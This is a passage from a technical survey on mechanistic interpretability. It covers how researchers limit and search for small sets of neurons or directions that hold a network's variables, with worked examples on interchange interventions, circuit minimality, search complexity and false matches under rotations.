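The axes do carry some more specific information. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared 12 language models with one another, with human brain responses and with linguistic features. They matched each target to the single coordinate that correlated with it best, then repeated this after rotating the model's activations. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. This small difference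 appeared in all 12 pairs of models. A rotation trained to find the best axes gave much higher correlations than the original axes for every target.

These results are correlational, so they do not show that the networks use those coordinates as variables. But they do suggest that a limit on neurons would miss much of what the residual stream represents. A direction can also be special without being an axis, as *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) finds for the direction that corresponds to the token a model currently predicts.

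### Sufficient and necessary supports

A support is sufficient for a variable if swapping its activations alone changes the output as the algorithm predicts. It is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour. Researchers usually remove activations by replacing them with zeros or their averages.

Suppose a network stores a variable twice, as c₁ and c₂. Both are 1 when the variable is true and −1 when it is false, and the network answers according to the sign of 2c₁ + c₂. Because 2c₁ outweighs c₂, swapping c₁ alone always has the predicted effect, so c₁ is sufficient. But if we set c₁ to 0, the network still answers correctly using c₂, so c₁ is not necessary. So even an IIA of 100% does not guarantee that we have found every place where the network stores the variable.

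In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, h₁ is necessary but not sufficient. Setting it to 0 makes four of the 16 answers wrong, but swapping it alone gives the predicted answer in only 69% of pairs. Necessity alone is weak evidence that a component holds a particular variable. For example, removing BERT's outlier coordinates damages the model but doesn't show which variable, if any, they hold.

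Researchers who study circuits, sets of components that together produce a behaviour, use a related pair of tests. Arora and colleagues measure how strongly the model's output favours the right answer when they keep only the circuit (faithfulness) and when they remove only the circuit (completeness). They scale both scores so that the whole model gets 1 and a model with every component removed gets 0. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. In the example with two copies, the size of 2c₁ + c₂ is 3 for the whole network, 2 with c₁ alone and 1 with c₂ alone. So the circuit consisting of c₁ has a faithfulness of 2/3 and a completeness of 1/3.

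Faithfulness is a different kind of sufficiency from the one that interchange interventions test. A faithful circuit must produce the whole behaviour, whereas a variable's support only has to control one intermediate quantity while the rest of the network keeps working. A variable could therefore have a tiny support inside a very large circuit.

Whether a circuit is faithful also depends on the values that replace the activations of the neurons outside it. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched for circuits in small image classifiers. For handwritten digits, circuits found by setting the other neurons to zero averaged 20 neurons, but only 58% of these circuits stayed faithful for all the replacement activations that a continuous range of inputs could produce. When the search required faithfulness for all those activations, every circuit met the requirement,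 and the average size was 17 neurons.

### Minimal supports

A sufficient support may contain parts that contribute nothing, so a limit on size should apply to a minimal one. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It has six components: v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, where ⊕ ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six with ⊕, which always gives x₂. A circuit is faithful if its components alone also combine to x₂.

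| Kind of minimality | What a faithful circuit must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere has fewer components | v₁ |

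Testing one component at a time can miss a smaller faithful circuit. Removing any one component from the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is faithful by itself. In the full network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ also changes the output, so all five components look necessary although v₁ alone is enough. A faithful circuit does not have to include v₁, because v₂ and v₄ together are also faithful. A variable may likewise have several minimal supports, in which case a size limit should require at least one of them to be small.

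These complications arise because adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues call a test of faithfulness monotonic if this never happens. They call a set of components a blocking set if removing it breaks the full network. With a monotonic test, every faithful circuit includes at least one component from each blocking set, and they prove that the smallest collection that does so is a smallest faithful circuit. Knowing which sets are necessary is then enough to work out which are sufficient, and vice versa.

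### Three hypotheses about encoding

Which of these requirements is reasonable depends on how networks encode information. Sutter and colleagues set out three hypotheses, each more permissive than the last.

1. The privileged bases hypothesis holds that networks encode information in their neurons. It would then be reasonable to require few neurons for each variable and disjoint sets of neurons for different variables, as constructive abstraction does.
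2. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces, of which single neurons are a special case. A limit on neurons would then reject real variables, but one could still require few dimensions after a rotation, with separate dimensions for different variables.
3. The non-linear representation hypothesis holds that the encoding may be curved in arbitrary ways. A limit on dimensions must then come with a limit on the map.

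Sutter and colleagues note that most evidence for the privileged bases hypothesis, such as the outlier coordinates, is indirect. The hypotheses may also suit different parts of the same network. A limit on the number of neurons is easier to defend for MLP activations than for the residual stream, because the MLP's nonlinearity privileges individual neurons. In the residual stream, a limit on the number of dimensions makes more sense.

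Requiring a variable to lie in one component can exclude some matches even if the encoding may be non-linear, because no map can extract information that the component lacks. For example, in a language model that processes text from left to right, the activations at one token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so no map can extract a variable from them that depends on later words. But at the last token, the residual stream normally identifies the entire prompt, so an arbitrary map can again match almost any algorithm.

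## How is a small set of components searched for?

After choosing whether to count neurons, dimensions or components, researchers still have to find a small support. They cannot try every set, because a network with 1,300 neurons has about 118 billion sets of four. Practical searches test only a tiny share of the possible sets, so the support they find depends on the search method as well as the network.

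### Adding one neuron at a time

The simplest method is greedy: at each step, it adds whichever neuron helps most. Sutter and colleagues searched this way when they left the neurons in their original coordinates. For a support S, they computed the loss

L(S) = −Σ log p(y | base input, with S taken from the source),

where y is the output the algorithm predicts and the sum runs over the training swaps. Every variable starts with an empty support. In each round, every variable gains one neuron, chosen to make the loss as small as possible, until the supports reach a maximum size that the researchers set.

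The search works on the hand-built network for hierarchical equality. For the variable B₁, swapping h₁ or h₂ alone gives the predicted answer more often than swapping nothing, while swapping h₃ or h₄ alone does not. The search therefore picks h₁ or h₂ first and then adds the other.

The method fails when no single neuron helps. Suppose a network receives two inputs, v and r, each 0 or 1, and should output v. It computes n₁ = r and n₂ = v ⊕ r, then outputs n₁ ⊕ n₂, which equals v. The algorithm has one variable, V, which is a copy of v.

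- Swapping nothing gives the predicted answer in 50% of pairs.
- Swapping n₁ alone flips the answer whenever base and source differ in r, which has nothing to do with v, so the score is still 50%.
- Swapping n₂ alone also scores 50%, because it gives the right answer only when base and source agree in r.
- Swapping both scores 100%.

In its first round, a greedy search therefore can't distinguish n₁ and n₂ from neurons that do nothing. In a layer with 998 such neurons, a search that breaks ties at random and selects at most ten neurons finds the pair only about 1.8% of the time. It would usually indicate that no small support exists, even though the variable has a support of two neurons.

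### Adjusting all the components at once

A mask avoids committing to one neuron at a time. It gives each neuron i a number mᵢ, which is 1 if the neuron belongs to the support and 0 if it does not. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, trained such a mask on a recurrent language model, which reads text one word at a time. They replaced each activation hᵢ with

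(1 − mᵢ)hᵢ + mᵢbᵢ,

where bᵢ is a replacement value that they also learned. To find neurons that control whether a verb is singular or plural, they minimised p(d)/p(t), the probability of the verb form the model preferred divided by that of the other form. The number of neurons in the mask, known as its L0 norm, had to stay within a budget α. They turned this limit into a penalty:

max over λ, min over m and b, of Σ p(d)/p(t) + λ(Σ mᵢ − α).

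The multiplier λ rises while the mask is over the budget and falls while the mask is under it. Gradient descent can't adjust numbers that are only ever 0 or 1, so during training each mᵢ is drawn from a distribution that covers the values between 0 and 1 but often gives exactly 0 or 1. Gradient descent then adjusts how likely the different values are.

Random masks can find the ⊕ pair. If a mask includes n₁ with probability m₁ and n₂ with probability m₂, the expected share of failures is ½(1 − m₁m₂). When both probabilities start at 0.5, raising either one reduces this share. With a penalty of λ per neuron, both probabilities rise if λ is below 0.25.

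De Cao and colleagues found that changing about five of the model's 1,300 hidden neurons when it processed the subject flipped its preferred verb form in 89% of sentences. Across 25 runs of the search, three neurons were in every solution, while three others appeared in 32%, 44% and 56% of runs. These results are weaker evidence than an interchange intervention because the replacement values were learned, and a neuron that can force an output doesn't necessarily carry the variable when the model runs normally.

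Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, looked for the components of the language model LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of x in a small arithmetic problem. They swapped in real activations from a second input and listed the effects the swap should have as desiderata, each consisting of an original input, an alternate input and a target output. Activations from a problem with a different x should produce that problem's answer, while activations from a problem with a different operation, such as minus instead of plus, should leave the original answer unchanged.

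If mᵢ is the share of component i's activation that comes from the alternate input, their objective amounts to

Σ (distance from the target) + λ Σ √mᵢ.

The square root pushes the mask towards all-or-nothing choices, since two half-replaced components add 1.41 to the penalty and one fully replaced component adds 1. The search selected nine attention heads and one MLP layer from a total of 1,640 heads and MLP layers. Swapping them gave the target answer in 84% of test cases for the first desideratum and 82% for the second.

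When Davies and colleagues dropped the second desideratum, the search again selected ten components, but only one had been in the first set. All ten were MLP layers, mostly late in the network. The new set scored 93% on the first desideratum and 11% on the second, probably because these layers write the finished answer instead of the value of x. Both sets would have met a limit of ten components, so the interventions were needed to rule out the wrong one.

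Newer searches also allow for interactions between neurons. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, examined the 16 neurons that a gradient estimate ranked as most helpful for translating English into French. Some of them lowered the score of the right word when changed alone, and the best change to one neuron could depend on another in a different layer. Their method sets a hard limit of n neurons and solves

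minimise the cross-entropy between the model's output and the right answer, with at most n non-zero sᵢ,

where sᵢ scales the amount added to neuron i. The search starts from the n neurons with the largest estimated effects. It then re-estimates the effects with the current changes in place, and revises both the set and the amounts. The aim is to steer a model towards a task, so the method adds fixed amounts instead of swapping activations, but a search for a variable's support faces the same interactions.

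### What should a component cost?

Many of these objectives have the form "intervention loss + λ × number of components", so each additional component adds λ to the objective. Suppose two neurons in an early layer, B and C, together hold a variable completely, and a later neuron, A, receives most of the information from them. Swapping B and C together never fails, while swapping A alone fails in 10% of pairs.

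| Support | Share of failed swaps | Total with λ = 0.02 | Total with λ = 0.2 | Total with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |
| A | 0.10 | 0.12 | **0.30** | 0.60 |
| B and C | 0 | **0.04** | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Of these candidates, the objective selects B and C when λ is below 0.1, A when λ is between 0.1 and 0.4, and none when λ is above 0.4. Raising λ from 0.02 to 0.2 therefore replaces B and C with A, a neuron in a different layer, rather than dropping just one of them.

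There is no principled way to set λ. De Cao and colleagues learned it during training, but they first chose the budget α by hand. Davies and colleagues tried several values and chose 0.03 because it gave about ten components, the smallest number that scored well on both desiderata in held-out problems. That rule is sensible, but it still depends on a judgment about what counts as scoring well.

One could try to derive the penalty λ from description length, the number of bits needed to write something down, which researchers have used to control the complexity of probes. Naming one of 1,640 components takes about 10.7 bits, so a component would be included if it reduced the total loss by more than 10.7 bits. But the total loss grows with the number of swaps, so the penalty per swap would depend on how much data the researchers collected. A component would have to save about 0.1 bits per swap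 in a test of 100 swaps, but only about 0.001 in a test of 10,000. Reporting accuracy at many support sizes, as Davies and colleagues did in an appendix, is more informative than reporting only the support that a particular λ selects.

### Learning the number of dimensions

DAS needs a fixed number of rotated dimensions for each variable, so finding a small number means training it again for each candidate. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number along with the rotation. Each variable gets the rotated coordinates between two movable boundaries, b₁ and b₂. During training, coordinate k moves from its base value towards its source value by the fraction

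Mₖ = sigmoid((k − b₁)/β) × sigmoid((b₂ − k)/β),

where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Suppose the boundaries are 0 and 100. When β is 10, coordinate 90 moves 73% of the way and coordinate 110 moves 27%, so gradient descent can tell whether shifting the boundary would help. Training gradually lowers β until each coordinate moves either completely or not at all.

The objective is the same cross-entropy as in DAS, with no penalty on the number of dimensions. This avoids having to choose λ, but a wider support with the same accuracy would score just as well. In practice, the supports shrank. Wu and colleagues studied Alpaca, an instruction-following model with seven billion parameters, as it judged whether a price lay between two bounds. An algorithm that checks each bound separately reached an IIA of 86%, about the same as the model's own accuracy of 85%, while two other algorithms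 peaked at 70% and 72%. In successful runs, each variable needed 5–10% of the 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400.

### Narrowing from coarse to fine

Boundless DAS still has to train a rotation at every layer and token where the variable might be. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) reduces this computation by first comparing how swaps affect the output.

1. For each algorithm variable, swap its value across many pairs of inputs and record how the algorithm's output changes. This list of changes is the variable's signature, uᵢ.
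2. Do the same for each candidate site in the network, such as a layer, a block of neurons or a single neuron, to obtain its signature, vⱼ.
3. Match the two collections by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to move a quantity from one set of places to another. Each variable starts with an equal share of "mass", and the method chooses the amounts Πᵢⱼ that go from variable i to site j by minimising

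   Σ Πᵢⱼ ‖uᵢ − vⱼ‖² + ε × KL,

   where the KL term penalises departures from an even spread. Most of the mass goes to sites whose swaps affect the output in the way the algorithm predicts.
4. Choose the best coarse site, such as a layer, divide it into smaller sites and match again.
5. Keep the K sites with the most mass, and choose K and the strength of the intervention by their accuracy on separate pairs.

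Chang and colleagues compared PLOT with a full DAS search on three tasks. In the second and third, the smallest sites were groups of principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. They also tried combining the two methods, using PLOT to choose the layer or time step and DAS to find the dimensions within it.

| Task | PLOT | Full DAS | PLOT, then DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
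| Hierarchical equality | 99.3% in 3.9 seconds | 99.7% in 184 seconds | not tested |
| Adding 4-bit numbers in a small recurrent network | 93.6% in 20 seconds | 99.1% in 55 seconds | 99.1% in 15 seconds |
| Multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2-2B | 86.1% in 68 minutes | 89.6% in 510 minutes | 87.5% in 25 minutes |

The accuracies are IIAs on test pairs. PLOT is most useful here for choosing where DAS searches. Used alone, it has little advantage over a trained mask on the multiple-choice task, where a mask over principal components scored 85.7% in 15 minutes.

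For hierarchical equality, PLOT searched individual neurons without rotation. In one run, it needed six neurons for one equality and five for the other. Geiger and colleagues' search among neighbouring neurons in a network of the same shape had reached at most 60%. The comparison is loose, because PLOT can combine neurons from different layers and vary the strength of the swap. But it suggests that the earlier failure came at least partly from the search rather than the absence of a small set.

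The size of a support also varies with the method. For the variable that records the correct multiple-choice option, one run of full DAS selected 32 dimensions. PLOT selected 141 with principal components and 512 with the original coordinates, and a mask over the original coordinates selected 1,152. DAS was also the most accurate of the four. A reported size is therefore at best an upper limit on the smallest support that would work equally well.

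PLOT has the same problem with ⊕. Swapping n₁ or n₂ alone produces a signature exactly as far from V's as the signature of a neuron with no effect. A coarse site containing both neurons would match V perfectly, but a final search over single neurons would again fail to find them.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that these difficulties are not just defects of particular methods. Their results concern multilayer perceptrons, with each neuron counted as one component.

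| Task | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find at most u neurons that reproduce the network's output by themselves | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most k neurons whose source activations produce the source's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal version of either, with no limit on size | Polynomial time | Open |

A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, since even checking an answer may mean searching through all inputs. The task in the second row is the closest to an interchange intervention. It resembles the search for a variable in the simplest case, where the variable is the algorithm's answer.

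The search remains hard even when the network is shallow, its weights are small or the requested set is small. Approximating the smallest set is also hard. Unless standard conjectures in complexity theory are false, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest possible size, or one arbitrarily close to that size in percentage terms.

These results describe the worst case. Trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. For the NP-complete problems, researchers can at least use existing solvers for logical satisfiability, which often work well in practice.

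Researchers can quickly find a quasi-minimal set, in which at least one component is known to be indispensable. The test fails with no components and succeeds with all of them. If components are added in some order, adding one of them must therefore turn failure into success, and repeatedly halving the range finds such a component. With 1,640 components, this takes about 11 tests.

Searches with stronger guarantees need more tests. Hadad and colleagues analyse a method that starts with every component and removes each one whose removal does no harm. One pass takes 1,640 tests. Repeating the passes until no single component can be removed without harm takes at most about 1.3 million tests, and the resulting set may still be far larger than the smallest one that works. In their six-component ⊕ network, for example, the method removes only v₆.

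ACDC, an influential circuit-finding method from 2023, also removes parts one at a time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that ACDC's result depends on the order of removal, the measure of harm, and the threshold for acceptable harm. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effects of many swaps at once. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) treats one of these, EAP-IG, as the state of the art among methods based on interventions. These faster methods do not guarantee that the set they find is the smallest.

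## How many false matches does a size limit remove?

A search through many candidate supports may find one that passes the intervention test by luck. A size limit makes this less likely because it leaves fewer candidates. How much it helps depends on what the limit counts and on why the false matches pass.

### Counting sets of neurons

Suppose a layer has 512 neurons and we look for a variable in sets of five. There are about 2.9 × 10¹¹ such sets. Assume that each test is one swap, that a wrong set passes it by luck half the time, and that the tests are independent. The expected number of wrong sets that pass all t tests is then the number of sets divided by 2ᵗ.

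| Allowed supports | Number of sets | Tests until about one wrong set is left |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 512 | 9 |
| Five neurons | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 38 |
| Ten neurons | 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 68 |
| 50 neurons | 8 × 10⁶⁹ | 232 |
| Any number of neurons | 2⁵¹² (about 10¹⁵⁴) | 512 |

A limit of five neurons removes almost all the candidate sets, but it reduces the number of tests needed only from 512 to 38, because each test halves the number of wrong sets that remain. Each swap takes little compute, so if chance matches were the only problem, researchers could do without the limit and run a few hundred more swaps.

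Real tests rule out wrong sets more slowly than this, because wrong sets often pass more than half the time, as h₁ alone does in the hand-built network for hierarchical equality. If wrong sets pass 90% of the time, it takes about 250 tests to rule out those of five and about 3,400 to rule out those of any size. The tests are also not independent. 100 prompts give 10,000 ordered pairs of base and source, but all of them reuse the same 100 lists of activations.

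Some unsuitable sets also pass every test. Suppose a variable occupies two neurons and the other 510 have no effect on the output. Then all of the about 22 million five-neuron sets that include those two will pass. Running more swaps cannot rule these sets out, but requiring a minimal support does.

### Counting directions

A limit on dimensions leaves far more freedom than a limit on neurons. We can specify a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional layer by listing k directions of d numbers each, or kd numbers in total. Recombining the k directions in any invertible way gives the same subspace, which makes k² of those numbers redundant. The choice of subspace therefore has kd − k² = k(d − k) free parameters.

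In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a single direction has 4,095 free parameters. A 300-dimensional subspace, about the size of the supports that Boundless DAS found in Alpaca, has over 1.1 million.

To compare the two kinds of limit more easily, we can assume that every weight in a direction is either +1/64 or −1/64. Counting opposite directions as one, there are then 2⁴⁰⁹⁵ directions. Under the same assumptions as before, it would take 4,095 tests to leave about one wrong direction, but only 53 to leave about one wrong set of five neurons in the same layer. Real directions can have other weights, so the actual difference is larger.

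With few inputs, this freedom is enough to fit any set of labels. Suppose we have 100 prompts, each with a list of 4,096 activations. We would normally expect these lists to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. We could then label each prompt by tossing a coin and still find one direction that separates heads from tails perfectly. An intervention test is harder to pass, because a swap along the direction must also change the output correctly. But a good score on the training prompts still means little, even for one dimension, because a direction fitted to coin tosses would fail on new prompts.

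### Larger supports and more flexible maps

Sutter and colleagues varied both the size of the support (the number of coordinates per variable) and the complexity of the alignment map. They used one-layer RevNets, whose hidden size controls how complicated a function they can learn, and looked for both equalities in the first layer of the network trained on hierarchical equality. The average IIA rose with the size of the support and with the RevNet's hidden size. They saw similar patterns in the other layers and for the algorithm that computes only the left equality.

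This rise is ambiguous on a trained network, because the network may really represent the equalities and a larger support could capture more of them. The scores of over 80% on random networks aren't ambiguous in this way, but each equality there had eight of the layer's 16 coordinates, so the two supports together filled the layer. The supports in the random language models were also large, at half the layer's dimensions. These results show that false matches are easy to find with large supports and flexible maps, but not how small a support must be to prevent them.

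Different restrictions can also remove different matches. In the task with six objects, Sutter and colleagues also examined networks they had not trained towards either algorithm. With rotations, the And-Or algorithm scored higher, especially in the later layers, where the score of And-Or-And fell towards 50%. With small one-layer RevNets, And-Or-And scored higher. It matched almost perfectly even with a hidden size of 4, while And-Or did not reach a perfect score in the second layer at any hidden size tested. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that training may have turned a simple encoding of And-Or-And into a non-linear one. If we had accepted whichever algorithm passed under a restricted map, our answer would have depended on which restriction we chose.

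### Random networks as a control

Rotations can also produce false matches. Sutter and colleagues note that methods of this kind have sometimes scored above chance on random networks. They cite *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark that compares such methods on linguistic tasks, and the paper that introduced DAS. *CausalGym* also adapted a control from research on probes to measure how much of a method's score could come from memorisation.

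A random network is therefore a better baseline than chance. If a rotation with a given support size scores 70% on a random network, a score of 75% on the trained one is weak evidence, even if guessing would score 50%. Repeating the comparison at several sizes would show where the random network's score falls to chance, and that size would be a better-justified limit than a round number of dimensions.

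The random baseline is imperfect because training changes the activations as well as the algorithm. It would be too strict for the smallest Pythia models, which were harder to match after training than before.

Testing on new inputs can expose false matches that a size limit leaves in place. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names not seen in training, they found no alignment with the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the RevNet still scored perfectly and the linear map scored reasonably high. The support was the same size in every case, so the choice of test sentences revealed the difference between the two models.

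### Checking every assignment in a tiny network

In very small networks, researchers can count the matches instead of estimating them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then looked for explanations in two ways.

- Starting from an algorithm, they tried all the ways of assigning hidden neurons to its intermediate logic gates and kept those with an IIA of 100%. For just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect assignments, after dropping any that another assignment subsumed. Both algorithms had perfect assignments.
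- Starting from the network, they removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept each circuit that still computed XOR. There were 85. They then labelled each neuron with a logic gate that fitted its activations, and found an average of 535.8 complete labellings per circuit.

The second method can leave many explanations even when every variable has only one neuron. In another XOR network from the paper, one neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are. The neuron computes NAND (true unless both inputs are 1) if we put the boundary between "true" and "false" below the middle level, and NOR (true only if both are 0) if we put it above. One of the sparsest circuits in this network had four hidden neurons and still allowed 24 labellings. A size limit cannot remove this ambiguity, because a variable cannot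 occupy less than one neuron.

An interchange intervention may resolve it, since copying the middle activation into another run shows how the rest of the network responds to it. The labellings did not have to pass such a test, so their number is weak evidence of how many matches would pass one. Méloux and colleagues also used interventions to test 56 formulas for XOR in the same network. Four had perfect assignments, so the test ruled out 52 without a size limit but still left four candidates.

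XOR has only four possible inputs, which gives 16 pairs of base and source for each variable. In four of those pairs, the base and source are the same, so the swap changes nothing. With so few tests, we should expect more matches as the number of neurons grows. Méloux and colleagues found this pattern when they trained networks of different sizes on simple logic gates. As they increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. The median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they counted only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components. These medians exclude networks in which they found no match. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one labelling.

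With ten hidden neurons, there are 59,049 ways to divide them between two variables and a leftover set, but only 90 if each variable may have just one neuron. That size limit would remove at least 99.8% of the candidates before any test. But it could still leave several matches, and it would reject every variable that needs two neurons. Méloux and colleagues concluded that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also asked why we should dismiss a quite different explanation just because it needs one more neuron.

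Their totals overstate the number of false matches in one respect, because the same algorithm found in two places counts as two incompatible explanations even though both can be right. For example, if a network computes OR in its first layer and passes the result through its second, both layers hold the variable.

Larger networks trained on more varied data may have fewer matches or more. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates, which suggests that a network with less spare capacity can be misread in fewer ways. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They used activations from real images, so the ambiguity was not limited to tasks with four inputs. In that experiment, however, they counted circuits and did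 not test variables with interchange interventions.

### When can locality identify the right variables?

Two papers from 2026 prove results that depend on a form of locality, in which some neurons belong to one variable and not to the others. Neither paper limits the number of neurons.

In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the algorithm from the network's activity instead of proposing one and testing it. They assume that one neuron influences another only by feeding one of a small number of hidden factors, which in turn feeds the other neuron. They prove that these factors form a causal abstraction of the system, so interventions on the factors correctly summarise interventions on the neurons.

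The paper's guarantee that the factors can be recovered from data depends on a further condition, the anchor assumption. Roughly, each factor must have at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one neuron that is fed only by that factor. Nobody has to know in advance which neurons these are. If the condition holds, along with the paper's other assumptions, the learned factors are the true ones up to simple changes such as renaming their values. All other neurons may serve several factors, so the anchor assumption is much weaker than requiring disjoint supports.

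The hand-built network for hierarchical equality has this structure. Its first hidden layer influences the second only through the sums p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄, which carry the algorithm's two variables, so we can treat p and q as the factors. The neurons h₁ and h₂ affect only p, and the third neuron of the second layer depends only on p. Likewise, h₃ and h₄ affect only q, and the fourth neuron of the second layer depends only on q. The first two neurons of the second layer depend on both factors, which the assumption allows.

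Trained networks usually lack such clean separation. In an ordinary layer, every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer, and few weights are exactly zero. A single factor that connects everything to everything can then describe which neurons influence which, but it gives no information about the algorithm. Several factors with anchors are possible only if some influences are absent, so one would have to ignore weak connections or train the network to have fewer connections. Saulus and colleagues expect neurons to cluster by concept because networks spread their computations over many neurons. That may be approximately true, but the anchor assumption requires some neurons to have no influence on others. They checked the theory on simulated systems with a known answer. They also examined what their method learned from a network that does arithmetic, but without checking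 it against a known answer.

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assume that we already have a correct assignment in which each variable has its own block of coordinates, and ask how far we can change the coordinates without making the assignment incorrect. This matters because some learning methods can recover a block as a whole but not the individual coordinates inside it.

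Their theorem identifies the changes that are always safe. We may apply any invertible function within each block and then reorder the coordinates, as long as we keep track of which coordinates belong to which variable. Any change outside this class breaks at least one possible assignment, though not necessarily the one we care about.

Suppose two variables are each stored in one coordinate with the value 0 or 1. Replacing (x₁, x₂) with (x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₂) loses no information, but the first variable now depends on both coordinates, so the variables no longer have separate supports. To set the first variable to 0, we now have to copy the second coordinate into the first instead of setting the first coordinate to 0, so the right setting depends on the current state of the network.

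The theorem permits invertible functions within a block. Such a function can move a variable from one coordinate to all of them, or the other way round, without changing the effect of intervening on the whole block. So if a method recovers only whole blocks, the number of coordinates a variable occupies inside its block is arbitrary. A size limit could reasonably apply to the block, but not to how concentrated the variable is within it.

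The theorem does not show how to find the blocks. It assumes an exact assignment, a network without randomness, and interventions that replace complete blocks. Zaghw and colleagues illustrated it with small autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. The artificial training data were a sum of two parts, and the autoencoders had a matching two-block structure. A reference autoencoder and four of ten others reconstructed the data well enough for the experiment. Changes to a block in the reference model had nearly the intended effect when transferred to the other four, with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012. The researchers used labelled examples to match the blocks to the variables, and left tests on real networks to future work.

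## Can a match confined to a single direction be false?

A match can be false even when a rotation confines each variable to a single direction, the smallest support that a limit on dimensions can require. The false matches in random networks came from non-linear maps with large supports, but a false match requires neither. A layer of two neurons is enough to show why.

### A two-neuron example

Suppose a language model continues phrases such as "The man next to the counter" with "is" or "are". One of its layers has two neurons, g and n. Neuron g encodes the subject's gender, with −3 for masculine and 3 for feminine, but no later part of the model uses it. Neuron n controls the verb, which is plural if n is positive and singular otherwise. All the test phrases have singular subjects, so n is always −1.

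Gender has no effect on the verb in this model. Swapping g alone changes a neuron that no later computation uses, and swapping n alone replaces −1 with −1. Swapping both neurons also leaves the verb singular.

We now swap along the direction (1, 1)/√2, which lies at 45 degrees to both neurons' axes. With "The man" as the base and "The woman" as the source, the activations are (−3, −1) and (3, −1), which differ by (6, 0). The swap adds the part of this difference that lies along the direction, (3, 3), to the base activations. The result is (0, 2), so the verb becomes plural.

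| Base | Source | Activations after the swap | Model's verb | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | Masculine | (−3, −1) | singular | singular | singular |
| Masculine | Feminine | (0, 2) | plural | plural | plural |
| Feminine | Masculine | (0, −4) | singular | singular | singular |
| Feminine | Feminine | (3, −1) | singular | plural | singular |

Algorithm 1 gives feminine subjects plural verbs. It agrees with the model in three of the four rows, but it is wrong even without a swap, because the model continues "The woman" with "is". Algorithm 2 stores the subject's gender in a variable G and outputs a plural verb only if G is feminine but the subject is masculine. In an ordinary run, G always matches the subject, so the verb is always singular, as in the model. Algorithm 2 is contrived, but it has an IIA of 100% with a rotation and a one-dimensional support,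 even though the model never uses gender.

### How a part can do more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, worked out when swapping along one direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole layer. Let Δ be the source's activations minus the base's, and let w list how much the output score rises when each neuron's activation rises by one. If the score depends linearly on the activations, swapping a set of whole neurons changes it by the sum of wᵢΔᵢ over that set. In the example, w is (0, 1) and Δ is (6, 0), so every term is zero.

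Swapping along a direction d of length 1 changes the score by

(w · d)(d · Δ).

Expanding this expression gives terms such as d₁d₂w₂Δ₁, which combine one neuron's variation with another's influence. Along the 45-degree direction, the variation in g moves n.

The perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, lowers n by 3, as much as the 45-degree direction raises it, so the two changes cancel in a whole-layer swap. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as long as curvature in the network's response is negligible. Swapping a part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole only if swapping the rest of the activations would have moved the output back.

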